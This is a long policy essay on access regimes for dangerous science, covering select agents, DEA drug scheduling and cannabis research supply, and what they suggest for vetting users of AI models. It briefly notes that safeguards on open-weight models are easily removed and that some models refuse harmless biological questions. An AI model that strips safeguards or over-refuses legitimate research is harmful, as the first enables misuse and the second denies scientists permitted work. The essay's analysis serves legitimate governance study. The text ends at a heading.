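# What access controls on dangerous science teach about restricting AI: select agents, export controls, genomic data, vulnerability sharing and other precedents

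## How access regimes work and how they fail

An access regime is a set of rules that lets only approved people or organizations use a controlled thing, under stated conditions. Governments run such regimes for anthrax cultures, heroin, classified files and the technical data behind weapons. Health agencies run them for patients' genomes, drug companies for clinical trial records, and software companies for flaws they have not yet fixed. The AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now also vet people who want to use their models' more advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

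Most of these things are dual-use, meaning they are useful for legitimate work but can also cause serious harm. That is the reason to restrict access to them rather than ban them or leave them open to everyone. The standard examples come from biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes AI tools that help vaccine developers judge how deadly or transmissible a new virus is. The same tools could help someone design a more dangerous variant. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) makes the same point about general-purpose models, whose ability to interpret biological data or guide a laboratory experiment could help a drug developer or a would-be attacker.

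### The five parts of a regime

Every access regime has a definition of what it controls, a test of who may have it, conditions of use, some form of monitoring, and sanctions. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Pharmacist's Manual* (2022) sets out all five for controlled drugs in American pharmacies.

US law defines controlled drugs by listing them, so an unlisted drug falls outside the regime. The list has five schedules, which sort drugs by whether they have an accepted medical use and how likely people are to abuse them or become dependent on them. Oxycodone, a strong painkiller, is in Schedule II, and cough mixtures with a little codeine are in Schedule V.

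Pharmacies and patients must each meet conditions to obtain controlled drugs. A pharmacy needs a state licence and a DEA registration, which it must renew every three years. It may not employ anyone with a felony conviction relating to controlled substances in a job with access to the drugs, unless the DEA grants a waiver. A patient normally needs a prescription from a practitioner who is treating a real medical need.

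As conditions of access, the pharmacist must keep the drugs locked up and hand them only to the patient or a member of the patient's household. For drugs in Schedules II to IV, the label must carry a warning that federal law prohibits passing them to anyone else. Monitoring is mostly bookkeeping. The pharmacy accounts for every transaction, takes a full inventory every two years and reports thefts and significant losses. A pharmacy that breaks the rules may get a letter of admonition, lose its registration, or face civil or criminal proceedings.

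The DEA says it has two responsibilities: keeping drugs from people who should not have them, and ensuring an adequate, uninterrupted supply for medicine and research. Denying everyone access would fulfill the first but not the second.

One of the pharmacy rules shows that the five parts can substitute for one another. If a patient needs a Schedule II drug at once and the doctor cannot provide a written prescription, the doctor may telephone the pharmacist instead. The pharmacist may then dispense only enough for the emergency, and the doctor has seven days to supply the written prescription. If it never comes, the pharmacist must report the doctor to the DEA. The regulators relaxed the initial requirement and compensated with a smaller quantity and a follow-up check. Designers of AI access schemes must likewise decide how much to require before granting access and how much to rely on monitoring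 afterwards.

### Five ways to fail

*Wrongful admission* means granting access to someone who misuses it, as when the pharmacist hires a technician with a clean record who then steals from the cabinet. A *leak after admission* occurs when controlled material or information passes from an approved user to someone not approved, as when an honest patient gives two spare tablets to a cousin with a bad back. Stricter screening would not prevent this leak, because the patient needed the tablets and meant no harm.

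*Wrongful exclusion* means refusing, delaying or deterring someone with a legitimate need, such as a cancer patient who spends the weekend in pain because the pharmacy wants another form filled in. It also affects scientists. Carter and Butchello interviewed people who build or fund biological AI tools and databases, and reported that checks of a user's legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee said some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. An AI model that refuses harmless questions has a similar effect, even without an application process. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of when models refuse biological requests, counts such refusals as a harm to legitimate science.

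*Displacement* happens when would-be misusers turn to a source that the regime does not cover. An addict whom a pharmacist refuses, for example, may buy from a dealer. Regimes often have such gaps from the start. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main US biosafety guidelines for genetic engineering bind only institutions that take grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, and leave much of the private sector to its own commitments. The gap is very wide for biological AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. This is not evidence that anyone has turned to an unguarded tool after being refused elsewhere.

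The last failure is *non-use* by the people the regime is meant to serve. The controlled thing is available and applications would probably succeed, but hardly anybody applies. Perhaps the material is less useful than its owners supposed, or the paperwork takes more effort than the result is worth. Non-use overlaps with wrongful exclusion when a long form deters people, and the two are hard to tell apart because a regime's records seldom include the reason somebody did not apply.

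Some of these failures are much more visible than others. A theft from a laboratory leads to an investigation and perhaps a legislative hearing, but an experiment that a researcher abandons after waiting four months leaves no record to count. The officials responsible for a regime therefore always have a reason to make the entry test stricter, regardless of which kind of failure does more harm.

### Why a stricter test turns away honest people

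Reviewers can't observe an applicant's intentions, so they rely on indirect evidence such as an institutional email address, a list of publications, or a colleague who vouches for the project. Suppose they combine this evidence into a score and admit everyone above a threshold. As long as the evidence is imperfect and nothing else changes, raising the threshold will admit fewer people who mean harm but reject more honest applicants.

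Stopping one more misuser can mean refusing many more honest applicants, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them intend misuse. A test that stops nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants will refuse about 509 people, of whom 500 are honest. A stricter test that stops all ten but wrongly refuses 20% of honest applicants will turn away about 1,500 more honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the one additional misuser could have done. It may well be for a pandemic virus, but it plainly is not for most drugs and datasets.

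A better test, unlike a stricter one, can reduce both errors at once, because the examiner learns more about each applicant and can tell the two groups apart more reliably. This takes more time and money, and long delays are a form of exclusion. Carter and Butchello warn that small developers with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even simple checks.

Specialists also disagree about what a better test looks like. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to weigh each case, so that a good scientist at an unfamiliar institution has a chance to explain herself. Bloomfield and colleagues, by contrast, think vague standards have led local committees to treat similar cases differently, and they want rules for pathogen data that leave little room for subjective judgment. CEPI, an international coalition that funds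 vaccines against epidemic diseases, also plans to set clear criteria in advance for its own AI system, so that responsible users anywhere in the world can get access. Both positions have merit, because fixed criteria protect applicants from a reviewer's whims but serve them badly if nobody had people like them in mind when writing the criteria. An independent appeal would help with either problem, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose one, along with a guaranteed time limit for decisions.

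### Items, information and hosted services

How much a regime can achieve after admission depends heavily on the sort of thing it controls.

Physical items are the easiest to control. A pharmacist can lock up restricted drugs and count them, so an inventory will show if forty tablets are missing. Dangerous pathogens are also physical items, but living cultures are harder to track this way because they multiply.

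Copying a file, unlike stealing an object, leaves the original in place, so an inventory finds nothing missing. The owner also can't get the copy back. People who guard information such as technical drawings, genomes, patients' trial records and unrepaired software flaws rely on contracts, personal trust and penalties after the fact. Technical aids exist but are immature. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss hidden marks that would let officials trace a leaked dataset to its source, but acknowledge that it is currently difficult to keep the marks intact through editing and laboratory work.

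The third kind is the hosted service, which stays on the provider's computers while users send it requests. The provider can require a login, record every request and close an account. For AI models the usual channel is an application programming interface (API), through which a user's software submits questions and receives answers. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) justifies putting risky biological models behind an API because developers can then check who the users are, watch for misuse and revoke access. Carter and Butchello use the same reasoning in their framework, which matches the strictness of vetting to the tool's risk and asks less of API users than of people who download the tool.

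Owners can sometimes change the kind of thing they control. A trusted research environment in effect turns information into a hosted service. It is a secure computing system in which approved users run their programs on data that they cannot take away, and staff may check the results before anything leaves. An AI company does the opposite when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. A hosted model then becomes an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist at the US research institute, reports that her team found several open-weight models comparable in capability to the leading ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She also stresses that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path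 to a biological attack.

Hosting also has limits. A provider can close a user's account, but it cannot take back answers the user has already seen. Logs are useful only if a person or program examines them. A provider can also protect only its own copy, so if a comparable model is free to download elsewhere, a user whose account is closed can switch to that one.

### Why AI developers look to older regimes

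One reason for the interest in vetting users is that inspecting requests works badly in biology. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do, so a filter that examines the design will miss new threats. They propose checking the user instead, through a three-level scheme that borrows from banks' identity checks against money laundering. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that such checks are useful because they let a developer open restricted capabilities to a virologist who needs them and shut out a user who tries to get round the safeguards.

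Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what AI developers could borrow from access controls in other fields. Banks must form a reasonable belief about who each customer is and check riskier customers more closely. US guidance recommends that DNA synthesis companies verify that a customer belongs to the scientific community. Some universities require researchers to submit dual-use experiments for approval. The paper suggests that AI developers could ask users for identity documents and a statement of intended use, then monitor whether their requests match the statement. From arms control, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites export controls, nuclear material accounting and chemical weapons inspections as partial models.

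Companies have begun to restrict access in practice. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes a life-sciences model that OpenAI opens only to vetted developers and selected government partners. But these arrangements are specific to individual companies. As of July 2026, according to *BioTIER*, checks based on institutional affiliation existed in neighbouring fields, but nobody had applied them systematically to AI and biosecurity.

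Bloomfield and colleagues write that in governing such data "we need not write on a blank slate", and this is true as far as it goes. But they also say that the US government's earlier research rules balanced safety and scientific freedom with varying success. DeepMind's account of bank checks sets out what the law requires and gives no figure for the crime that the checks prevent. It does mention that customers found a way round one reporting rule, after which legislators made the evasion itself an offence. A well-established procedure may be a poor one. Anyone who offers an older regime as a model for AI ought to be able to answer these questions about it:

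- What exactly did the regime control, and was it an item, a body of information or a hosted service?
- How many people did it vet? Ten incidents among 500 approved users and ten among 500,000 are very different records.
- What went wrong, and was the trouble at the door or after it?
- What did the regime cost, counting staff and equipment but also work that researchers delayed, moved or never started?
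- What does anyone know of its effect on misuse? A decade without an attack may mean that the regime stopped the attackers, or that there were none.

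## Registering laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a US government list, and a laboratory must register before it may possess, use or transfer one. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, along with ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and several crop pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The program grew in stages, and most of its rules date from the months after incidents exposed gaps in the earlier ones.

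### How the rules grew

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris bought three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria by mail order from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris, an Ohio man, had trained in microbiology and was linked to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. No law prevented him or anyone else from owning the bacteria. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) is an insider's account of what followed. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that drafted the government's response.

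The supplier's own rules required customers to run an established laboratory, and Harris lied to get past them. He grew impatient and telephoned to ask where his order was. When he described the experiments he planned, the staff became suspicious and called the CDC. Police found the vials, still unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud, because possessing plague was not itself an offence.

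A federal review then found rules that kept dangerous animal and plant pathogens within qualified laboratories, but none that did the same for human pathogens. Congress responded in April 1996 with a section of a wider anti-terrorism law. It told the health department to list dangerous agents, judging each by its effect on human health, how contagious it is and whether vaccines or treatments exist. It also required the department's rules to keep the agents available for legitimate research and teaching. From April 1997 anyone who shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the CDC, but a laboratory that only kept cultures it already had did not need to.

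That omission mattered in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory with the Ames strain, the one in the letters. The CDC knew only of laboratories that had sent or received anthrax since 1997, so its list was probably incomplete.

Congress passed two laws in response. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and barred several categories of "restricted persons" from select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended registration to possession and use, and allowed the government to inspect. The present programme dates from 2003, when rules under the second law took effect.

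The last major change began in July 2010, when President Obama issued an executive order telling the agencies to identify the most dangerous agents on the list and protect them more heavily. The resulting category, Tier 1, includes anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. According to *Trimming tiers* (2025), a review of how agents might leave this category, laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, limit how many people have access, restrict entry outside business hours, install intrusion detection and hold annual briefings on insider threats. About half of all registered laboratories hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

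### From application to inspection

An organization applies to the Federal Select Agent Program by naming the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms they will use and the work they will do. Inspectors visit to confirm all this before the programme issues a certificate, which the organization must normally renew every three years. According to the programme's latest annual report, 230 organizations were registered at the end of 2024. Universities made up 36% of them and state or local government laboratories 29%.

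Approval can be slow. The programme was considering 15 new applications in 2024, 12 of which had arrived in earlier years. It approved seven, including one from 2019. The annual report does not explain the delays, and some may have occurred because applicants' laboratories were not ready. Registered organizations also need approval when their plans change. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, of which 551 revised the description of existing work.

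Each person who will have access needs a security risk assessment, in which an FBI unit searches electronic records to check whether the person falls into a barred category. The barred categories include people with a conviction or pending indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, people who are in the country illegally, people with a dishonourable discharge, and most visitors from countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Officials can also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism. The employer, rather than the FBI, decides whether the person needs the agent.

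At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held a current approval. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about one in 235 decisions. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had a conviction, three used drugs illegally, one was under indictment and one fell under a mental health provision. Four appealed and lost. Refusals had stayed between 10 and 30 a year since 2015.

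None of the 18 refusals was based on suspected terrorism. The check may also deter people who know they would fail it, but they do not appear in the figures. The refusals alone are therefore poor evidence of how many dangerous people the programme keeps out.

Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, some unannounced. Most were verification visits, which focus on the parts of a laboratory where breaches are most likely. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one organization for a possible fine over its inventory records, and two were working through voluntary plans to correct their faults. In 2025, the programme issued 88% of its 164 inspection reports on time, despite a 43-day gap in government funding (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

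### Approval for shipments and experiments

A laboratory that wants to send a select agent to another must get the programme's approval first, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024, half as many as in 2015. Unregistered organizations may send agents but not receive them, and they sent 75 of the 231. Those 75 were either imports or involved agents found in a diagnostic specimen.

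A registered laboratory still needs separate permission for some "restricted experiments", such as making an agent resistant to a drug when that could hinder control of the disease. *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that researchers submitted 618 possible cases between 2006 and 2013. Reviewers decided that 91 met the definition, approved 31 with suitable safety measures and refused the other 60.

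The reviewers turned down about two-thirds of the restricted experiments they considered, while the personnel check now rejects fewer than 1% of people. The two rates come from different years and measure different things, but they suggest that much of the regime's selectivity comes from limiting what approved scientists may do. In 2024 the programme received only two requests for restricted experiments and approved both.

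### Thefts, losses and releases

A laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A release includes a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet, even if the agent never leaves the building. Unregistered laboratories must report too, because a hospital may discover that a patient's sample contains a select agent only after its staff have handled it.

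| Reports in 2024 | Number | What follow-up found |
|---|---:|---|
| Theft | 0 | Not applicable |
| Loss | 9 | Eight were record-keeping errors; the laboratory recovered the ninth item |
| Release at a registered organization | 83 | 69 people received medical monitoring or treatment; no illness |
| Release at an unregistered organization | 190 | 876 people received medical monitoring or treatment; no illness |

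Eight of the nine losses involved no missing material, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary of the year. Staff had typically used up or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory.

The releases are more informative. More than nine in ten of the people who needed medical attention after a release worked at unregistered organizations. Registered staff expect to handle these organisms and have the equipment for them, whereas a hospital technician may open a sample of tularaemia at an ordinary bench. This is some evidence in favour of the safety rules, but it isn't a fair test of them because the two kinds of laboratory do such different work.

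Registered organizations filed about one release report for every 107 approved people. This rate counts only accidents that staff reported, and it is weak evidence about misuse.

The programme states that since 2003 work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness or death among the general public. This statement does not rule out illness among the workers or show that the programme prevented any attack.

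### An authorized scientist and a failed sterilization

The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist authorized to handle anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Justice Department and the FBI closed the case in February 2010, having decided that he acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so he was never tried.

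As part of the case against Ivins, investigators linked several unusual genetic variants among the spores in the letters to a flask in his keeping. A National Research Council committee reviewed this work at the FBI's request and published its findings in 2011. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but said that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed and that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the investigation or take a position on Ivins's guilt.

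If the FBI is right, this was a wrongful admission that a criminal records check would probably not have prevented. Ivins was a respected scientist with no known conviction and a legitimate need for the material. A panel of psychiatrists who studied his medical records with a court's permission concluded in 2011 that the records contained ample warning, which the people responsible for his access had not followed up. The suitability assessments for Tier 1 are meant to catch such cases. They rely on colleagues and doctors to report what they see, and a scientist who fears for his job has a reason to hide his troubles from both.

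The second case was an accident. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax, irradiated it to kill the spores, and supplied the material to laboratories developing tests and detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that its sample could still grow. A Defense Department review that July found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for more than a decade. The review counted 86 recipient laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and the total later rose. No one is known to have fallen ill.

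The transfer rules did not help, because they apply to live agents and everyone believed these were dead. Once Dugway labelled a batch as inactivated, it could go to people with no registration or FBI check. This was a leak after admission, and it went on so long because the one test meant to detect it, the check for surviving spores, was unreliable. The review criticized the lack of a common scientific standard for killing the spores and confirming that they were dead. Any regime that exempts a "safe" version of a controlled item likewise depends on whoever certifies it as safe.

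Such exemptions are still useful. Researchers can apply to have a weakened strain taken off the list, and the programme publishes each exclusion so that others can work with that strain without registering. In 2024 the programme received one new exclusion request, for a weakened African swine fever virus, and denied it.

### Outside the register

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical test kits. Over the following months local and federal officials found about a thousand laboratory mice and containers labeled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the organisms that cause tuberculosis and malaria.

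The CDC said it saw no evidence of select agents. A House of Representatives committee disputed the value of that statement in a November 2023 report, complaining that the CDC had refused to test the samples and that a freezer was labeled "Ebola". The authorities had destroyed the biological material by then, so nobody can now determine whether it contained select agents.

According to the CDC, Reedley did not breach the select agent rules, because HIV, tuberculosis and malaria are not on the list. A private company with no federal grant could hold them without routine federal checks. If the committee's suspicion is correct, the laboratory held a listed agent and the programme's staff did not know the laboratory existed. In either case, its discovery depended on a city employee who was looking for building violations.

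Select agents turn up in unregistered places. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary on a training company's website, cites a government notice as counting at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. That figure is second-hand and, even if correct, includes only discoveries that somebody reported.

A person with enough technical skill could also evade controls on laboratory stocks by obtaining agents from nature, since most exist in soil, animals or other living things, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The agents occur commonly enough that laboratories notified the programme of 1,484 identifications from diagnosis or verification in 2024, including 145 human specimens containing the bacterium that causes tularaemia. The registry can make it harder to obtain a dangerous strain from a laboratory,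 but it cannot close off every other supply. Morse notes that scientists have questioned whether it would stop a trained microbiologist at all.

The regulations also leave a gap in their coverage of genetic information. They cover DNA and RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or the toxic form of a listed toxin. But according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal analysis, they cover only whole genomes, not shorter "sequences of concern", which are fragments that could contribute to harm without being a complete pathogen.

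The rules also cover only physical material, not sequence data. A vial of smallpox virus is among the most tightly controlled objects in the world, yet anyone can read the virus's genome in a public database. Scientists had good reason to publish such sequences, since diagnostic tests and vaccines depend on them. Turning a sequence into a living pathogen would also take equipment, materials and considerable skill. Still, registration gives the government no record of who has read a published genome and no way to recall copies. The pathogen data rules that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would help more with new findings than with data that is already public.

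### What the rules cost

The best-known attempt to measure the burden on research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010). They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations in the literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They also divided the number of papers by the research money awarded.

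After 2002 the field grew by most of these measures, with more papers, more authors and a faster influx of new people, but it produced far fewer papers per dollar. *Biosecurity laws hobble research* (Grant) reports that anthrax research fell from 17 papers per million dollars to 3. *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* (Graber) reports a fall from 14 to 6 for Ebola and no change for the comparison organism. Dias and colleagues summarize this as a roughly two- to five-fold increase in the cost per paper.

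The two- to five-fold increase is better understood as the joint effect of the regulations and a rise in biodefence spending, with the regulations' share unknown. Annual biodefence funding at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases went from about $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion from 2004. A field that grows that fast has to train newcomers and equip laboratories before it gets many results, and some of the money goes to products rather than papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* research cannot separate the two effects, because that research was not subject to the new rules but also did not share in the funding growth. Papers are also a crude measure of knowledge, and the study covered just two organisms.

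Their share was probably not trivial, judging by what scientists told the team. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that everyone she spoke to complained of the paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long and research money was going to guards, walls and security cameras. Staff had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory, although such records are a weak safeguard because the organisms multiply.

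Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's institute, said that clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month when she arrived in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer could wait six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory where training begins. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to obtain a virus sample from a US soldier who had caught Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Afghanistan and died in Germany. She blamed that partly on other countries' laws, which had come to resemble the American ones. The Army also adds its own requirements, so the delays she described reflect a whole system of controls, of which the select agent rules are one part.

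Other researchers stopped altogether, at least for a time. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes how the CDC's rules halted the work of John Galgiani of the University of Arizona, who wanted to know why valley fever, a lung disease that strikes about 50,000 people a year, had become epidemic in the south of the state. The fungus that causes the disease was no longer on the list by the end of 2024. People were already catching the disease from the soil around them, so the delay did harm even if the security concern was sincere. The National Academies record a broader worry that the regulations may impede research that could protect people from these agents.

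The regime has become smaller. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012. At the end of 2024 there were 230 facilities and 8,902 people. The three organizations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Some of the longer decline may reflect changes to the list or laboratories consolidating their collections, and some may reflect scientists choosing an easier organism to study. The programme publishes how many organizations leave and how many people it refuses, but it does not count the researchers who looked at the requirements and never applied.

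## Registering researchers who study Schedule I drugs

Scientists need special permission to study Schedule I drugs, as they do for anthrax, but millions of Americans take these drugs outside the laboratory. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 created five schedules of drugs and reserved Schedule I, the strictest, for those with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Schedule I includes heroin, LSD, MDMA (ecstasy) and most cannabis. Doctors cannot prescribe these drugs, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), people may legally make or possess them only for federally approved studies.

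Cocaine, methamphetamine and fentanyl are in Schedule II because they have medical uses. Scientists still need a DEA registration to study them, traditionally one for each place of business. They need a separate registration to study a Schedule I drug. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the DEA has also had to approve the protocol, or written plan, for each Schedule I experiment, even when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing the same plan.

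Medical use is a poor guide to how much harm a drug could do if it left a laboratory. Fentanyl is in Schedule II, which has easier rules for researchers. Thousands of its chemical relatives are in Schedule I, even though the effects of many are unknown and some may have no effect.

### From protocol to first dose

In *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator-Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research*, Barkholtz and Naviaux (2026) describe the approvals for their small Wisconsin trial comparing delta-9-THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, with delta-8-THC, a close relative that shops sell widely. A pharmacologist who wanted to run a similar trial would take these steps.

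She first needs the FDA's permission to give people an unapproved drug. Her application has to cover the drug's chemistry, manufacture and known toxicity, along with the full protocol. The drug must meet pharmaceutical manufacturing standards that federal regulators do not impose on state-licensed cannabis shops. Making and testing a suitable product can cost more than $100,000. She has to find much of that money before she can compete for a federal grant, because reviewers want evidence that the trial is feasible.

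Meanwhile she applies to her university's ethics board. She then needs an authorization from Wisconsin's Controlled Substances Board, which can take months and covers one investigator at one site. If she changes the protocol or the formulation, she must go back to the board.

She can apply for the DEA registration only after that, enclosing the approvals she has collected so far. The DEA consults the health department, so the FDA looks at the trial a second time. DEA staff inspect the building and check the backgrounds of her team, and she may have to install a safe, cameras and a tracking system.

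Psychedelic trials take one to two years or longer to get from a finished protocol to a volunteer's first dose, according to *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* (Barnett, Vest and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes former FDA and DEA employees. The paper also estimates that finding and altering rooms for treatment and drug storage can take from several months to more than a year.

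Schedule I status causes only part of that wait. Any trial of an unapproved drug in people needs approval from the FDA and an ethics board, and hospital committees are slow to give up rooms for many kinds of projects. Isolating the effect of Schedule I status would require a comparison with a similar trial of a Schedule II drug, and Barnett and colleagues do not report the DEA's share of the wait separately. A chemist who does not give the drug to people needs no human-subjects review, but still needs the registration and, in many states, a licence.

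Federal record-keeping requirements are light once the work starts. The DEA requires an inventory every two years, whereas Barnett and colleagues recommend one every month and report that some institutions require daily counts in front of a witness. The registered scientist is personally responsible for the stock. As with the Army's pathogen laboratories, some institutions add their own precautions to what the government requires.

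### One supplier of cannabis

An approved scientist also needs a supplier, and for about half a century American cannabis researchers had only one, the University of Mississippi. It began growing cannabis under a federal contract in 1968, and the DEA licensed nobody else to grow it for research. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to start a second farm. A DEA administrative judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009, arguing that the existing supply was adequate and that a second grower would conflict with an international drug treaty.

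The main complaint was that the Mississippi product did not resemble what people used. Daniela Vergara and colleagues compared it in 2017 with cannabis from dispensaries in four American cities and found that the government's cannabis had much less THC and less variety. A trial of weak cannabis is of limited help to a doctor whose patients buy much stronger products. Sue Sisley, who tested the government's cannabis on veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, said that some of it was mouldy. These scientists had passed every check, but the rules still kept them from getting the cannabis they wanted to study.

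The DEA announced in 2016 that it would license more growers but did not license the first until 2021, after Sisley's research institute had sued over the delay. In December 2022 Congress passed the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which gave the DEA 60 days to approve a complete research application or ask for more information. The Act also required the Attorney General to review each year whether researchers had enough cannabis. Barkholtz and Naviaux nevertheless reported in January 2026 that there were few authorized suppliers and that researchers still had difficulty obtaining the range of products sold to the public.

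The supply rules loosened again in April 2026, when the Justice Department moved FDA-approved cannabis products and state-licensed medical cannabis to Schedule III. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes For FDA-Approved Marijuana* (2026), registered researchers may now use cannabis from state licensees that also hold a federal registration. Recreational cannabis and synthetically derived THC stayed in Schedule I. Manufacturers generally make delta-8-THC by chemical conversion, so a trial like the one in Wisconsin would probably gain little from the change.

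Neither the April order nor the proposal to move the rest of cannabis to Schedule III is settled. Opponents of the order have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, where the parties proposed a timetable that runs to 19 February 2027, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026). A DEA judge is considering the broader proposal. He paused that case in September after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that neither the DEA nor the FDA had complete procedures for scheduling decisions. He later ruled out further hearings and set 5 November 2026 for the last briefs, Legal 500 reports.

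### The evidence of lost research

The best-known case against these rules is a 2013 article by David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. They argued that drug laws had held back both brain research and new treatments. They explained well how that could happen, but they were scientists who wanted the law changed, and they did not estimate how many studies it had prevented.

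Nutt's 2015 essay *Illegal Drugs Laws* gives a more specific example. His group was developing legal relatives of MDMA to treat the involuntary movements that affect some people with Parkinson's disease. Shops began selling similar compounds for recreation, and Britain banned a whole chemical family that included the group's compounds. The project stopped because some of its sites could not afford Schedule 1 licences, the British equivalent of the American registration. Legislators prefer to ban whole families because underground chemists can otherwise evade a ban by slightly altering a molecule. But these bans also cover untested compounds, some of which might have been useful.

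A US National Academies committee that reviewed the health effects of cannabis in 2017 concluded that its Schedule I status impeded research, and that scientists often could not get the quantity, quality or type of cannabis they needed. The R Street Institute's *How a Drug's Schedule I Status Restricts Research* reports that Nora Volkow, as director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said the cumbersome process put researchers off. Her view is useful because her institute funds research on addiction and she had no obvious interest in making drugs look safe. But it was an informed impression, and she did not estimate how many scientists were deterred.

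*A bibliometric analysis of the cannabis and cannabinoid research literature* found 29,802 publications between 1829 and 2021, with output rising since the 1960s, so Schedule I did not stop people from writing about cannabis. However, that total combines clinical trials with every other kind of paper. When Barkholtz and Naviaux searched databases of papers and trials in December 2025, they found less clinical and pharmacological work on cannabis than on widely used psychoactive substances that are not controlled. The rules may have pushed scientists towards surveys and observation, which don't require them to give anyone the drug, but the substances also differ in other ways, including who is willing to pay for trials.

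Funding matters at least as much for research on psychedelics. *Effects of psychedelics on neurogenesis and broader neuroplasticity* suggests that a 1971 United Nations prohibition may have delayed research, but also reports that interest grew substantially over the past two decades, while the drugs were still in Schedule I. Barnett and colleagues describe funding as arguably the biggest obstacle to trials that investigators start themselves. The NIH did not directly support a modern study of psychedelic treatment until 2021.

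Dias and colleagues counted anthrax papers before and after the pathogen laws, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for a drug that moved into Schedule I, using a similar unscheduled drug for comparison. The evidence supports the claim that the rules delay projects and stop some of them, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much research the country has lost.

### Diversion from laboratories

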